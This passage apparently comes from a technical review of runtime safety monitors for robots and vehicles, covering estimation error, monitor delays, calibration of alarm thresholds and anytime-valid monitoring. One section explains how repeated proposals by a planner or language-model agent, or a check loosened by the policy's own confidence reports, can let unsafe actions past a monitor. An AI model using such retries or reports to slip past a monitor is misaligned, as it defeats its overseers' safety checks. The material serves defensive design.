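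The guaranteed shortfall is zero until δ reaches γ₁ and then grows smoothly, at a rate that γ₂ controls. With only the squared term, the guarantee would cover a larger set than the original for any disturbance above zero. With only the linear term, it would cover the original set for disturbances up to γ₁ and then end abruptly.

An error in the estimated state changes the controller's command, so Nanayakkara and colleagues treat it as a disturbance to the input. This gives two thresholds for the estimation error. Below the first, the theorem guarantees that the system stays within the original safe set. Between the two, it guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set, and above the second it guarantees nothing. Larger correction coefficients raise these thresholds at first, but very large ones make the controller so sensitive to small changes in the estimate that the thresholds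 fall again, and adding more correction can then reduce safety.

A safety margin can make a robot less useful, as in a simulation where a robot had to stay in a corridor while following a route that went outside it. The researchers chose estimation errors that made the robot appear further inside the corridor than it was. With the ordinary filter, the robot violated the safety condition at errors as small as 0.1. With both coefficients set to 2 and the same error of 0.1, it stayed close to the middle of the corridor and did not try to follow the route. That setting suits much larger errors, but it restricts the robot even when the actual error is small.

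Any exact guarantee of this kind requires a bound on the error, and Gaussian noise has none. Engineers instead use intervals that contain the true value most of the time, but these are easy to combine wrongly. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a state made up of 13 quantities, each with a 95% interval. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are right at once only 51% of the time. To guarantee 95% overall, each interval has to extend about 2.89 standard deviations either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Repeated checks add to the problem, because an interval that is almost always right at one moment can be wrong at some point during a long drive.

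### When no single action is safe

Suppose a drone appears to be heading straight for a pole, but its position estimate may be off by half a metre to either side. It should steer left if it is actually to the left of the pole, and right if it is to the right. The ideal filter would choose an action that is safe in every state consistent with the measurements, but there may be no steering command that does this, in which case the drone can only slow down or stop.

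In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared filters on this kind of task by simulating a four-rotor drone 1,000 times for each filter and error level. With an ordinary filter, 0.1% of runs were unsafe when the error parameter was 0.1, and 17.7% were unsafe when it was 0.3. The filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues had no unsafe runs at 0.1. At 0.3, 15.5% of its runs were unsafe with both coefficients set to 0.2, and 3.8% were unsafe with both set to 1.

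A filter that required one action to be safe for all possible states had no unsafe runs at either level, but 2–3% of runs did not reach the goal in time. In a simpler simulation of a vehicle moving in a plane, the filter made the vehicle hesitate in front of the obstacle and arrive late. On the drone, it also took 45 milliseconds per decision, compared with about half a millisecond for the ordinary filter, and the extra delay can be dangerous.

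The filter that Rober and colleagues propose allows for the worst possible state when it calculates how h would change on its own, but uses only the estimated state to calculate the effect of steering. It can therefore commit to one side of the pole. Its guarantee doesn't cover cases where the estimate puts the drone on the wrong side, although a further calculation can confirm that a particular action is safe. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network and has no formal guarantee. Neither version had an unsafe run in 1,000 runs at each error level, which is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 0.3% for each combination of version and error level.

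The researchers also tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot whose estimate of the distance it had walked was up to 18% too low, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided the obstacles in 10 of 10 trials with the learned filter and in 7 of 10 with the ordinary one. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, but the recorded paths show how position errors led to the three collisions.

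Measurement-robust filters can also run out of acceptable actions, even when there is no choice between left and right. Their correction grows with the error bound. If the input has too little influence on h, no action can offset the correction, and the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that such a filter may not exist even where an ordinary control barrier function does. A slight increase in the error bound can then leave the filter with no acceptable action, so the designers must specify in advance what the machine does when that happens.

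### Why missed danger and lost usefulness cannot both be low

Better software cannot always resolve the ambiguity. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every monitor, however it works. Take two states and an action that is safe in the first but not in the second. Let α̅ be the highest probability with which the monitor may approve an unsafe action in the second state, and β the highest probability with which it may refuse the action in the first. Let δ now stand for the total variation distance between the data that the monitor receives in the two states. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event. It is zero if the data look the same in both states, and one if they always tell the states apart. Then

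α̅ + β + δ ≥ 1

In the dangerous state, the monitor approves the action with probability at most α̅. The data in the safe state differ from those in the dangerous state by at most δ, so the monitor approves the action in the safe state with probability at most α̅ + δ. But it must approve the action there with probability at least 1 − β, so 1 − β cannot exceed α̅ + δ.

Suppose a person is standing either half a metre back from the kerb, in which case the vehicle may continue, or half a metre into the road, in which case it must stop. The sensor measures the person's position once, with Gaussian noise, and the designers allow the monitor to miss 1% of the dangerous cases. The table compares the theorem's minimum share of needless stops with the lowest share that any rule based on this single reading can achieve.

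| Standard deviation of the sensor | Distance δ between the data | Needless stops, minimum from the theorem | Needless stops, best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.95 | 4% | 5% |
| 0.5 m | 0.68 | 31% | 63% |
| 1 m | 0.38 | 61% | 91% |

Usefulness declines continuously but quickly as the noise grows. Deliberately corrupting the monitor's inputs can turn this continuous decline into a sudden drop, as Al-Eryani proves for one class of monitors.

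More readings help if their errors are independent. For a linear sensor with Gaussian noise, the distance δ grows at most as the square root of the number of readings. If the two states produce identical data, more readings don't help.

The theorem applies only where the two states call for different decisions, so a system can still be safe. A fence along the kerb would rule out the dangerous state in advance. The vehicle could also pass everyone near the kerb at 3 m/s. At that speed it can stop within 2.4 m, including its reaction time, so driving on is safe in both states. If no ordinary action is safe in both, the monitor can hand over to a fallback. Wan and colleagues list these three options for systems that never knowingly accept an unsafe action, and a designer who tolerates some risk has more options. The limit holds for a single decision, and retries by the policy can increase the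 risk further.

### Learned monitors under noise

A learned monitor often has no function h and no known limit on how strongly it reacts to an error, so engineers have to measure its response to noise. In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) measured this response in monitors for artificial pancreas systems, which track blood glucose and dose insulin automatically. The monitors check each dosing command and raise an alarm if they predict dangerously high or low glucose.

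The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on simulated data from 20 patient profiles. The feedforward network has no memory, while the recurrent network processes the last 30 minutes of data. They then added Gaussian noise to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 times that of the readings. They scored the monitors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards caught, and is 1 for a perfect monitor.

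In the first of two patient simulators, the recurrent network was the better monitor without noise, with an F1 of 0.93 compared with the feedforward network's 0.89. Noise reduced its F1 by 36.8% and the feedforward network's by only 9.1%. This reversed the ranking, so a designer who compared the two only on clean data would have chosen the monitor that performs worse with noise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that noise disturbs both the recurrent network's current input and its memory of earlier readings.

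In the second simulator, the feedforward network's F1 rose with the noise. The network had been missing many hazards, and the noisy readings probably triggered many more alarms, some of them correct. The share of alarms that were correct fell. A patient with this monitor would face more interruptions despite the higher F1. The experiment measured the monitors' predictions but not how noisy alarms would affect a patient's glucose.

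Zhou and colleagues turned knowledge about the task into 12 rules, such as that stopping insulin is unsafe while glucose is above its target. They penalised the networks during training for predictions that contradicted the rules, which reduced the share of predictions that changed under noise by up to 22.2% on average. On clean data, the feedforward network also became more accurate, but the recurrent network became less accurate, with its F1 falling from 0.93 to 0.86 in the first simulator and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the second.

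## Slow monitors and the time left to act

A monitor with perfect measurements still fails if its alarm comes too late. The monitor takes time to gather evidence of danger (detection) and then to compute a verdict and select a response (decision), and brakes and motors take time to act (reaction). All three stages must fit between the onset of danger and the last moment when the fallback can still prevent harm.

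Suppose a pedestrian steps out at a distance D in front of a vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a. During a total delay T, the vehicle covers a distance vT at full speed, which leaves D − vT for braking. Braking to a standstill takes v²/(2a), so the longest delay that avoids a collision is

T_max = D/v − v/(2a)

For the delivery vehicle, with v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and a pedestrian 20 m away, T_max is 2 − 1 = 1.0 seconds. With a longer delay, the vehicle is still moving when it reaches the pedestrian. Its impact speed w satisfies w² = v² − 2a(D − vT), which simplifies to

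w = √(2av(T − T_max))

This holds until T reaches D/v, here 2 seconds, when the vehicle hits the pedestrian without having braked at all.

| Total delay | Impact speed when driving at 10 m/s | Highest driving speed that avoids an impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | no impact | 10 m/s |
| 1.1 s | 3.2 m/s | 9.7 m/s |
| 1.2 s | 4.5 m/s | 9.4 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 7.1 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 10 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

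Harm is zero up to the limit and then rises steeply. The first tenth of a second beyond the limit adds 3.2 m/s to the impact speed, and the next adds 1.3 m/s. The rise is steepest at the limit because the last metre of braking removes the most speed. It slows the vehicle from 3.2 m/s to zero, whereas the first metre slows it from 10 to 9.5 m/s. A monitor whose total delay has always been 0.95 seconds has never caused an impact in this situation, but if it slows by 0.15 seconds, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s.

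The last column shows how the same delay affects the vehicle's speed if the designers know about it in advance. They can limit the speed to √(a²T² + 2aD) − aT, which falls gradually as the delay grows. Allowing for a delay of 1.5 seconds makes the vehicle 15% slower but avoids the 7.1 m/s impact that the delay would otherwise cause.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets a similar deadline. It defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The vehicle has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends, so detection time plus reaction time must be less than the interval (*Centralization potential of automotive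 E/E architectures*, 2024).

The pedestrian example differs in two ways. The standard's interval starts with a fault in the vehicle, but a pedestrian can step out in front of a vehicle that has no fault. Braking also delays contact. If the vehicle doesn't brake, it reaches the pedestrian at 2 seconds. If it starts braking at 1.0 second, it stops at 3 seconds and still avoids the collision. A designer who required the vehicle to stop within 2 seconds would therefore reject a safe vehicle, because the deadline that matters is the last moment to start braking.

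Someone also has to decide when a hazardous event begins, and Jones and colleagues write that this currently relies on subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Testers inject a fault, measure the time until the score crosses a threshold, and take the shortest time over many driving situations. The standard then requires designers to divide the interval among the components but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

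The shortest time matters because one difficult situation can use up all the available time. For the delivery vehicle, T_max is 1.0 second with a pedestrian at 20 m, 0.5 seconds at 15 m and zero at 10 m. Such cases are easy to miss in an average. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) estimates how long before a cyclist's closest approach a camera system would alert a pedestrian. The mean over 19 dangerous scenarios was 3.3 seconds, more than the 0.84 seconds an attentive pedestrian needs to react. But when a cyclist swerved at the last moment, the alert came at the closest approach and left no time to react.

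### Where the time goes

A chain of components can be slow even if every component meets its own deadline, so *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls for a limit on the total delay from sensor to actuator. Suppose four components each run ten times a second and always finish within 100 milliseconds. At each component, new information may wait almost 100 milliseconds for the next run and another 100 milliseconds for the result. Over four components, the delay can reach almost 0.8 seconds, most of the delivery vehicle's time budget. Moving the functions onto one central computer can shorten the chain, but it creates a single point of failure.

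Computing times vary, and the longest can be far above the average. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* considers a fixed worst case too pessimistic and an average unsafe, and recommends stating the probability that the reaction takes longer than a given time. Rare overruns will still happen, so the fallback needs the highest priority on the computer, and the system should detect a likely overrun while the calculation is still running. The system also needs to check for missing data, because a program that only waits for its inputs cannot detect that they have stopped arriving. In an emergency-braking example in *Maxwait* (2026), a timer triggers the processing of lidar and radar data, so the program detects a missing reading within a bounded time.

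Some of the detection time is unavoidable, because a monitor may need to observe a situation for some time. In *Dual Stress*, a simulated one-tenth-scale car drives at about 3 m/s through crossing traffic. One of its alarms measures how hard the car's controller has to work to keep clear of other vehicles. It needs about one second of observation, and it gave no warning of vehicles that crossed an intersection faster than about 2 m/s. A separate set of 15 detectors, based mainly on predicted distances, warned of the same vehicles about 4 seconds ahead.

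In the main experiment, 2,000 scenarios produced 309 collisions that braking could have prevented. A warning counted as usable if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment to brake. The two kinds of alarm together gave a usable warning in 231 cases. In the other 78, an alarm also sounded, but the best one typically came 0.05 seconds after the last moment to brake. A tester who checked only whether an alarm sounded before each collision would have found no misses.

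Delaying every sensor measurement by 50 milliseconds, or one control cycle, raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 578, and a 100-millisecond delay raised it to 969. The alarms did not operate the brakes in these runs, so the extra collisions must have come from the controller acting on old data. A slow sensor that the controller and monitor share therefore affects both, as a dirty shared camera does.

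A timely alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. The researchers reran 85 collisions for which only the controller-based alarm had given a usable warning. With full braking from the moment of the alarm, 82 of them no longer happened. The researchers did not test braking at moments without an alarm, so some of the benefit may come from braking regardless of the alarm. *RESCUE* shows why such comparisons matter. Its monitors for robot policies passed 61 of 75 checks of detection and timing, but in the main tests, which used strong policies, none was shown to be better than never intervening.

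### Delays that the design allows for

A safety filter can compensate for a known delay by checking the future state instead of the present one. It records the commands it has sent that have not yet taken effect. It uses these and a model of the machine to calculate what the state will be when a new command takes effect, and applies the safety condition to that state.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car approaching a slower vehicle when the car's engine and brakes respond 1.2 seconds late. The car starts at 20 m/s, 105 m behind a vehicle moving at a constant 14 m/s. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car violated the limits on both following distance and acceleration. With a filter that predicted 1.2 seconds ahead, it kept to both limits and moved as it would have without the delay. When the filter assumed a delay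 of only 0.6 seconds, the car again came too close.

An added safety margin restored safety even with the wrong delay. Kiss and colleagues treat the prediction error as a disturbance and tighten the filter's condition with the same kind of two-part correction that Nanayakkara and colleagues use for errors in the estimated state. The guarantee has the same form, with safety lost gradually past a threshold. An unexpected delay can therefore cause gradual failure if the designers have added a margin for it. The guarantee holds only if the commands already on their way when the filter starts are safe, because the filter cannot recall them. The limits on distance and braking can also conflict, leaving no acceptable command, so the designers have to check that both can be met at once.

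The designers may not need to know the delay exactly. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, simulated a filter whose model does not include the delay. The filter checks whether holding the current command for several steps would keep the system within its limits. With a delay of one step, the system stayed within its limits when the filter checked three steps ahead. An upper bound on the delay may therefore be enough to choose how far ahead the filter checks, although the evidence comes from a few simulations.

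A constant delay is easier to allow for than a variable one, even if it is longer on average. Xu and colleagues describe a scheme that applies every command at the start of the next control cycle, even if the command is ready early. The delay is then exactly one cycle, provided the calculation never takes longer.

In the cruise-control simulation, the vehicle ahead never changed speed, but a pedestrian can turn or start running during the delay. No model of the delivery vehicle will predict this, so the monitor has to allow for any movement the pedestrian might have made since the last measurement.

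### Shields for late observations

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, build shields that do this for any delay up to a chosen maximum. Like the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, theirs come from solving a game between the system and its environment. The construction has three steps:

1. An algorithm solves the game as if there were no delay, which gives the safe actions for every state.
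2. The algorithm adds the delay one step at a time. With a delay of three steps, the shield knows the state three steps ago and the system's actions since then, but not the environment's moves. It may allow only actions that are safe in every state that could have resulted. A state that is already hopeless with a delay of one step is also hopeless with two, so the algorithm discards it before continuing. This keeps the calculation manageable in practice, although in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the delay.
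3. The designers choose a rule for replacing unsafe actions. One rule favours states that would remain safe under the longest delay, and the other favours states that are the most steps away from any unsafe state. The shield doesn't know the current state, so it picks the action with the best average over all the possible ones.

The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving program deliberately made more reckless. Each step lasted half a second, and the delays ranged from zero to three steps, or 1.5 seconds. The model underestimated the car's braking and overestimated its acceleration to leave a safety margin.

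In the first scenario, two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield controls one of them. When there was no delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and for longer in total, but it often released the brakes and applied them again because it was braking for worst cases that then did not happen. The cars did not collide in any of the situations tested.

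In the second scenario, a pedestrian near a crossing can move 1 m per step in any direction. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may have moved up to 3 m closer to the car since the last observation, so the shield starts braking earlier. The car never violated the safety rule, which forbids driving faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian ahead. But the shield occasionally had no safe action left, because its model rounds positions and speeds. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. This computation happens before the car drives, so it does not slow the monitor.

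A third experiment measured how much service was lost. A robot collects treasures in a grid of cells while a child chases it, and the shield prevents collisions. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, for the rule that maximises the number of steps to an unsafe state. The other rule gave similar results.

| Delay | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
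| 0 steps | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collects 37% fewer treasures. The loss is substantial, but it grows moderately with each added step, and the collision guarantee holds as long as the delay stays within the chosen maximum. If a shield built for a delay of two steps receives its observations three steps late, the pedestrian in the driving scenario may be a metre closer than any position the shield accounts for. The experiments did not test this case, so they do not measure the harm from an unexpected delay.

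### Keeping robots away from people

Factory robots that work near people often pay for delay with distance. In a method called speed and separation monitoring, a robot has to stop before a moving person can reach it. The method appears in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, from 2016. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 revision of the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218-2 has taken over the specification's content. The smallest permitted gap, the protective separation distance, is

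S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_h + Z_r

The first term is the distance a person walking at speed v_h covers while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s). The second is the distance the robot covers at speed v_r before it starts to brake, and B is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_h and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification uses 1.6 m/s for v_h.

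For example, a robot might move towards a person at 1 m/s, react in 0.1 seconds and then need 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. If C and the two uncertainties add up to 0.2 m, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m, and each extra centimetre of uncertainty adds a centimetre. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the distance is 2.13 m, and the area that people must keep out of is almost four times as large.

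If the monitor slows to 0.5 seconds while the distance stays at 1.09 m, the protection can disappear completely. The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s and meet after about 0.42 seconds, before the robot begins to brake.

### Human reviewers as slow monitors

Some systems pass doubtful cases to a person, such as a remote assistant for robotaxis or an employee who approves the actions of a software agent. The reviewer is then part of the monitor, so its delay depends on how many other cases are waiting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

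The simplest queue model shows how the delay grows. Let s be the mean time that a reviewer needs for one case, and let ρ be the utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. The mean time from a request to its answer is

W = s/(1 − ρ)

The table uses a mean review time of one minute. In this model the time to an answer is exponentially distributed with mean W, so the share of answers that take longer than t is e^(−t/W).

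| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 14% |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 61% |

Increasing the load from 54 to 57 requests an hour, a rise of less than 6%, doubles the mean time to an answer. Above 100% utilisation, the backlog and the waiting time grow for as long as the load lasts. At 63 requests an hour, for instance, the backlog grows by about three cases an hour.

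The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. One reviewer answers every request in order of arrival, takes no breaks and works at the same speed however long the queue is. Nobody withdraws a request, and the load stays constant long enough for the queue to settle. At 95% utilisation, settling takes about a day, so a reviewer who starts each shift with an empty queue will do better than the figures in the table.

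Other assumptions change the figures considerably. If every review takes exactly one minute, the mean time at 90% utilisation is 5.5 minutes instead of 10. Two reviewers who share a queue, each busy 90% of the time, answer in about 5.3 minutes on average. Software agents that stop work until they get an answer cannot send further requests in the meantime, which limits the queue. Bursts of requests lengthen the queue, for example when one road closure stops many vehicles at once. A reviewer under pressure may also speed up and check less carefully, so answers arrive sooner but more dangers are missed.

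Reviewers can work as monitors only where the system can safely wait for minutes, as a parked vehicle or an unsent payment can. Even then, the delay depends on the automatic monitor that selects the cases. If that monitor already sends a reviewer 54 cases an hour, three more false alarms an hour double the average time that a genuine alarm waits for an answer.

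## Miscalibrated alarms and repeated attempts

Many monitors reduce their measurements to a single score that rises with apparent danger, and they sound an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous situations but also interrupts more of the safe ones. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 in safe situations and 3 in dangerous ones.

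| Threshold | Dangerous situations missed | Safe situations interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1% | 25% |
| 1.36 | 5% | 9% |
| 2.33 | 25% | 1% |

Calibration means choosing the threshold that gives a stated rate for one of the two errors, false alarms or missed dangers. The rate of the other error then depends on how well the score separates danger from safety. Because danger is usually rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, the middle threshold produces about 90 false alarms for every real one.

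### Setting a threshold from past examples

In practice nobody knows the true score distributions. Conformal calibration doesn't need them because it uses only the ranking of recorded examples. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 faults of a camera system, along with the monitor's score for each. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the fifth lowest. If the next fault arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the fault only if its score is among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5%.

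This works even if the score is useless, but the threshold is then so low that the monitor interrupts about 95% of safe situations. The method also needs enough recorded faults. With 19, the threshold has to be the lowest score among them, which gives a miss rate of 1/20. With fewer, only a monitor that always sounds the alarm can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%.

The 5% miss rate is an average over the sets of faults the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that misses more faults. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is 14% with 19 recorded faults and about 2.5% with 99. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method by Tong and colleagues that keeps the error rate below a chosen level with high probability. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, engineers need at least 59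 recorded faults.

Recorded faults are often scarce, so many robotics researchers calibrate monitors on successful runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. It takes the highest smoothed score from each successful run and uses these scores to set a threshold that few new successful runs should exceed. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that sounded an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet a 5% limit on false alarms and miss 95% of failures.

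### When operation differs from calibration

The ranking argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the cases does not affect their probabilities. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, this does not strictly hold for working robots, because successive measurements are correlated and the data shift as the environment, the operators' behaviour, the hardware and the sensors change.

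New tasks can cause a similar problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates its alarms on tasks that a robot policy has seen and uses the same thresholds on unseen tasks. Successful runs had similar scores on seen and unseen tasks. However, thresholds do not always transfer this well, as the high false-alarm rate of the *RESCUE* monitors showed.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* includes the difference in its bound on missed alarms. With n recorded faults,

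probability of a missed alarm ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + d

Here δ is the chosen error rate, and the second term allows for rounding in the ranking. The last term, d, is the total variation distance between the faults during calibration and those during operation. The limit theorem on indistinguishable states uses the same measure.

If dirt on a lens lowers every score in the Gaussian example by 1, then d is 0.38, and with δ = 5% and n = 99 the bound rises from 6% to 44%. With the threshold at 1.36, the actual miss rate rises from 5% to 26%. If the scores fall by only 0.5, the miss rate rises to 13%. Misses therefore increase gradually as the scores drift.

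In practice d is usually unknown, and the researchers write that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. An engineer who can justify an upper limit on d can compensate by calibrating more strictly. For example, if d is at most 2%, a threshold calibrated for 3% still guarantees 5%. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a similar correction, which widens the margins around a predicted path. Both corrections cause more false alarms.

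Retraining the policy can also increase d, because the policy influences which situations arise. The safety-filter proof in the first section holds for any policy, but Wan and colleagues point out that conformal calibration on one system's runs does not give a guarantee that holds for any policy. A new version of the policy may therefore need a new threshold even if nothing else has changed.

### Testing the bound on a taxiing aircraft

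The fallback-safe controller always keeps a fallback plan that does not need the camera. The plan is guaranteed to work only if the camera's position estimate has stayed within a set tolerance, so the monitor has to sound the alarm no later than the first estimate outside it. The researchers calibrate on the score at that first bad estimate in each run. This gives them independent examples even though successive images within a run are correlated.

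The researchers tested the method in a flight simulator on an aircraft that taxis down a runway and must stay within 6 m of the centre line. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. They trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The monitor's score measures how badly a second network, trained on the same images, reconstructs the current camera image. The fallback brakes the aircraft to a stop.

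The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, with almost no false alarms even at a bound as low as 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

The researchers drew the weather for the calibration and test runs from the same distribution and collected the calibration data in a way that keeps d at zero. The experiment therefore supports the first two terms of the bound but did not test how misses increase in unfamiliar weather.

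### Repeated attempts

A check can have the right error rate for a single proposal and still fail if the policy may try again after a rejection, as many planners and language-model agents do. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. If every proposal is unsafe and the check's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of k proposals is

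1 − 0.95^k

This probability is 0.40 for 10 attempts and 0.92 for 50. Ordinary variety among the policy's proposals is enough to defeat the check, even if the policy is not trying to.

Usually some proposals are safe, and the policy stops trying once a proposal passes the check. Retries then add more risk when a larger share of proposals is unsafe. Suppose the check admits 95% of safe actions and 5% of unsafe ones. If half of the proposals are unsafe, the action that passes is unsafe 5% of the time. If 90% are unsafe, the figure is 32%, compared with a 4.5% chance that an unsafe action passes when the policy gets only one attempt.

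The errors on different attempts may also be related. If a single wrong measurement would make the check admit every unsafe proposal, and the check reuses that measurement, the risk stays at 5% however often the policy tries. In the worst case, each unsafe proposal gets through under different circumstances, and no two of these circumstances occur together. The risk is then 5% times the number of attempts, which reaches 50% after 10 attempts and 100% after 20. A designer who does not know how the errors are related has to allow for this worst case.

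Taking a fresh measurement for each attempt can make matters worse, because one wrong reading is enough to allow an unsafe action. Extra independent readings helped in the braking example because any correct reading would trigger the brakes.

A simple remedy is to limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted error rate among them. If the permitted rate is 5% over ten attempts, each check may wrongly admit an unsafe action only 0.5% of the time. This stricter check also rejects more safe actions, and the overall guarantee no longer holds if someone later raises the limit on attempts.

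Wan and colleagues recommend certifying the whole set of allowed actions instead. The monitor calculates a region that contains the true state with, say, 95% probability, and allows only actions that are safe in every state in that region. If the true state is inside, all the allowed actions are safe, so the policy cannot find an unsafe one by trying repeatedly. The risk for that decision stays at 5% or less. Wan and colleagues prove that the highest probability that any policy carries out an unsafe action equals the probability that the allowed set contains one.

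The policy must have no other route to the actuators, and nothing it reports may loosen the check. For example, skipping the check whenever the policy reports high confidence would remove the protection. If the set is empty, the system uses its fallback, so poor sensors reduce service rather than safety, as long as the region still contains the true state as often as intended.

### Monitors learned as robust Markov models

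Thresholds can also be wrong because a monitor's risk estimates rest on too little data. Some monitors estimate risk with a Markov model, which lists a system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to another. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) applies this to a landing aircraft like the one in the first section, when a vehicle may cross the runway. The monitor uses its noisy position readings so far to calculate the probability of each state, then averages the risk over those states.

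The probabilities in such a model come from data that may not include rare events. If a vehicle has approached the runway ten times without crossing, its observed crossing rate is zero, but the true probability could easily be 20%.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* replaces each probability in a Markov model with an interval that narrows as data accumulate. The monitor uses the highest risk given by any model within those intervals. In a benchmark with two robots, ordinary Markov monitors underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the interval monitors almost always overestimated it. In another benchmark with very rare states, some ordinary monitors rated highly dangerous situations as low-risk.

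The interval monitors are slower. In one benchmark, they took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8. They can also underestimate the risk if the model leaves out relevant variables, as they did in a simplified board game. In the largest landing scenarios, none of the learned monitors came close to the ideal one.

### Alarms that remain valid under continuous checking

Intervals help only while they contain the true probabilities, so a second monitor can check whether they still do. Repetition is a problem here too, because a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would give about 36 false alarms an hour. Anytime-valid monitoring instead limits the probability of any false alarm during a run, however long the run lasts.

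The method works like a series of bets against the model. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and reinvests it at every step. The bets must be fair, meaning the stake cannot grow on average if the model is correct. An alarm that sounds when the stake reaches 20 then has a probability of at most 1/20, or 5%, of ever sounding falsely.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a line. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. The highest average multiplier the model allows is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. If wind raises the true success rate to 95%, a stake of 1 typically grows by about 4.6% per move and reaches 20 after roughly 67 moves.

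Their monitor spreads its stake over 300 betting rules, because nobody knows in advance which rule will reveal a mismatch. They tested it on 925 combinations of environment and model. Whenever the model was valid, false alarms stayed below the 5% limit. The new monitor missed the mismatch in 5.0% of the runs where an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, detected one, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two older designs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also limits false alarms over all checking times, for a different kind of safety proof.

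Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, used such an alarm to stop a robot arm by locking its joints. Their monitor tracks a learned function that should not increase on average while the arm behaves as expected. A pre-trained policy carried out three tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate, and a run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. The researchers injected six faults, including rotating the movement commands by up to 180° and pushing the hand with a constant force.

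The paper compares three versions of the alarm threshold. The standard one is constant, the patient one starts higher and falls, and the impatient one starts lower and rises.

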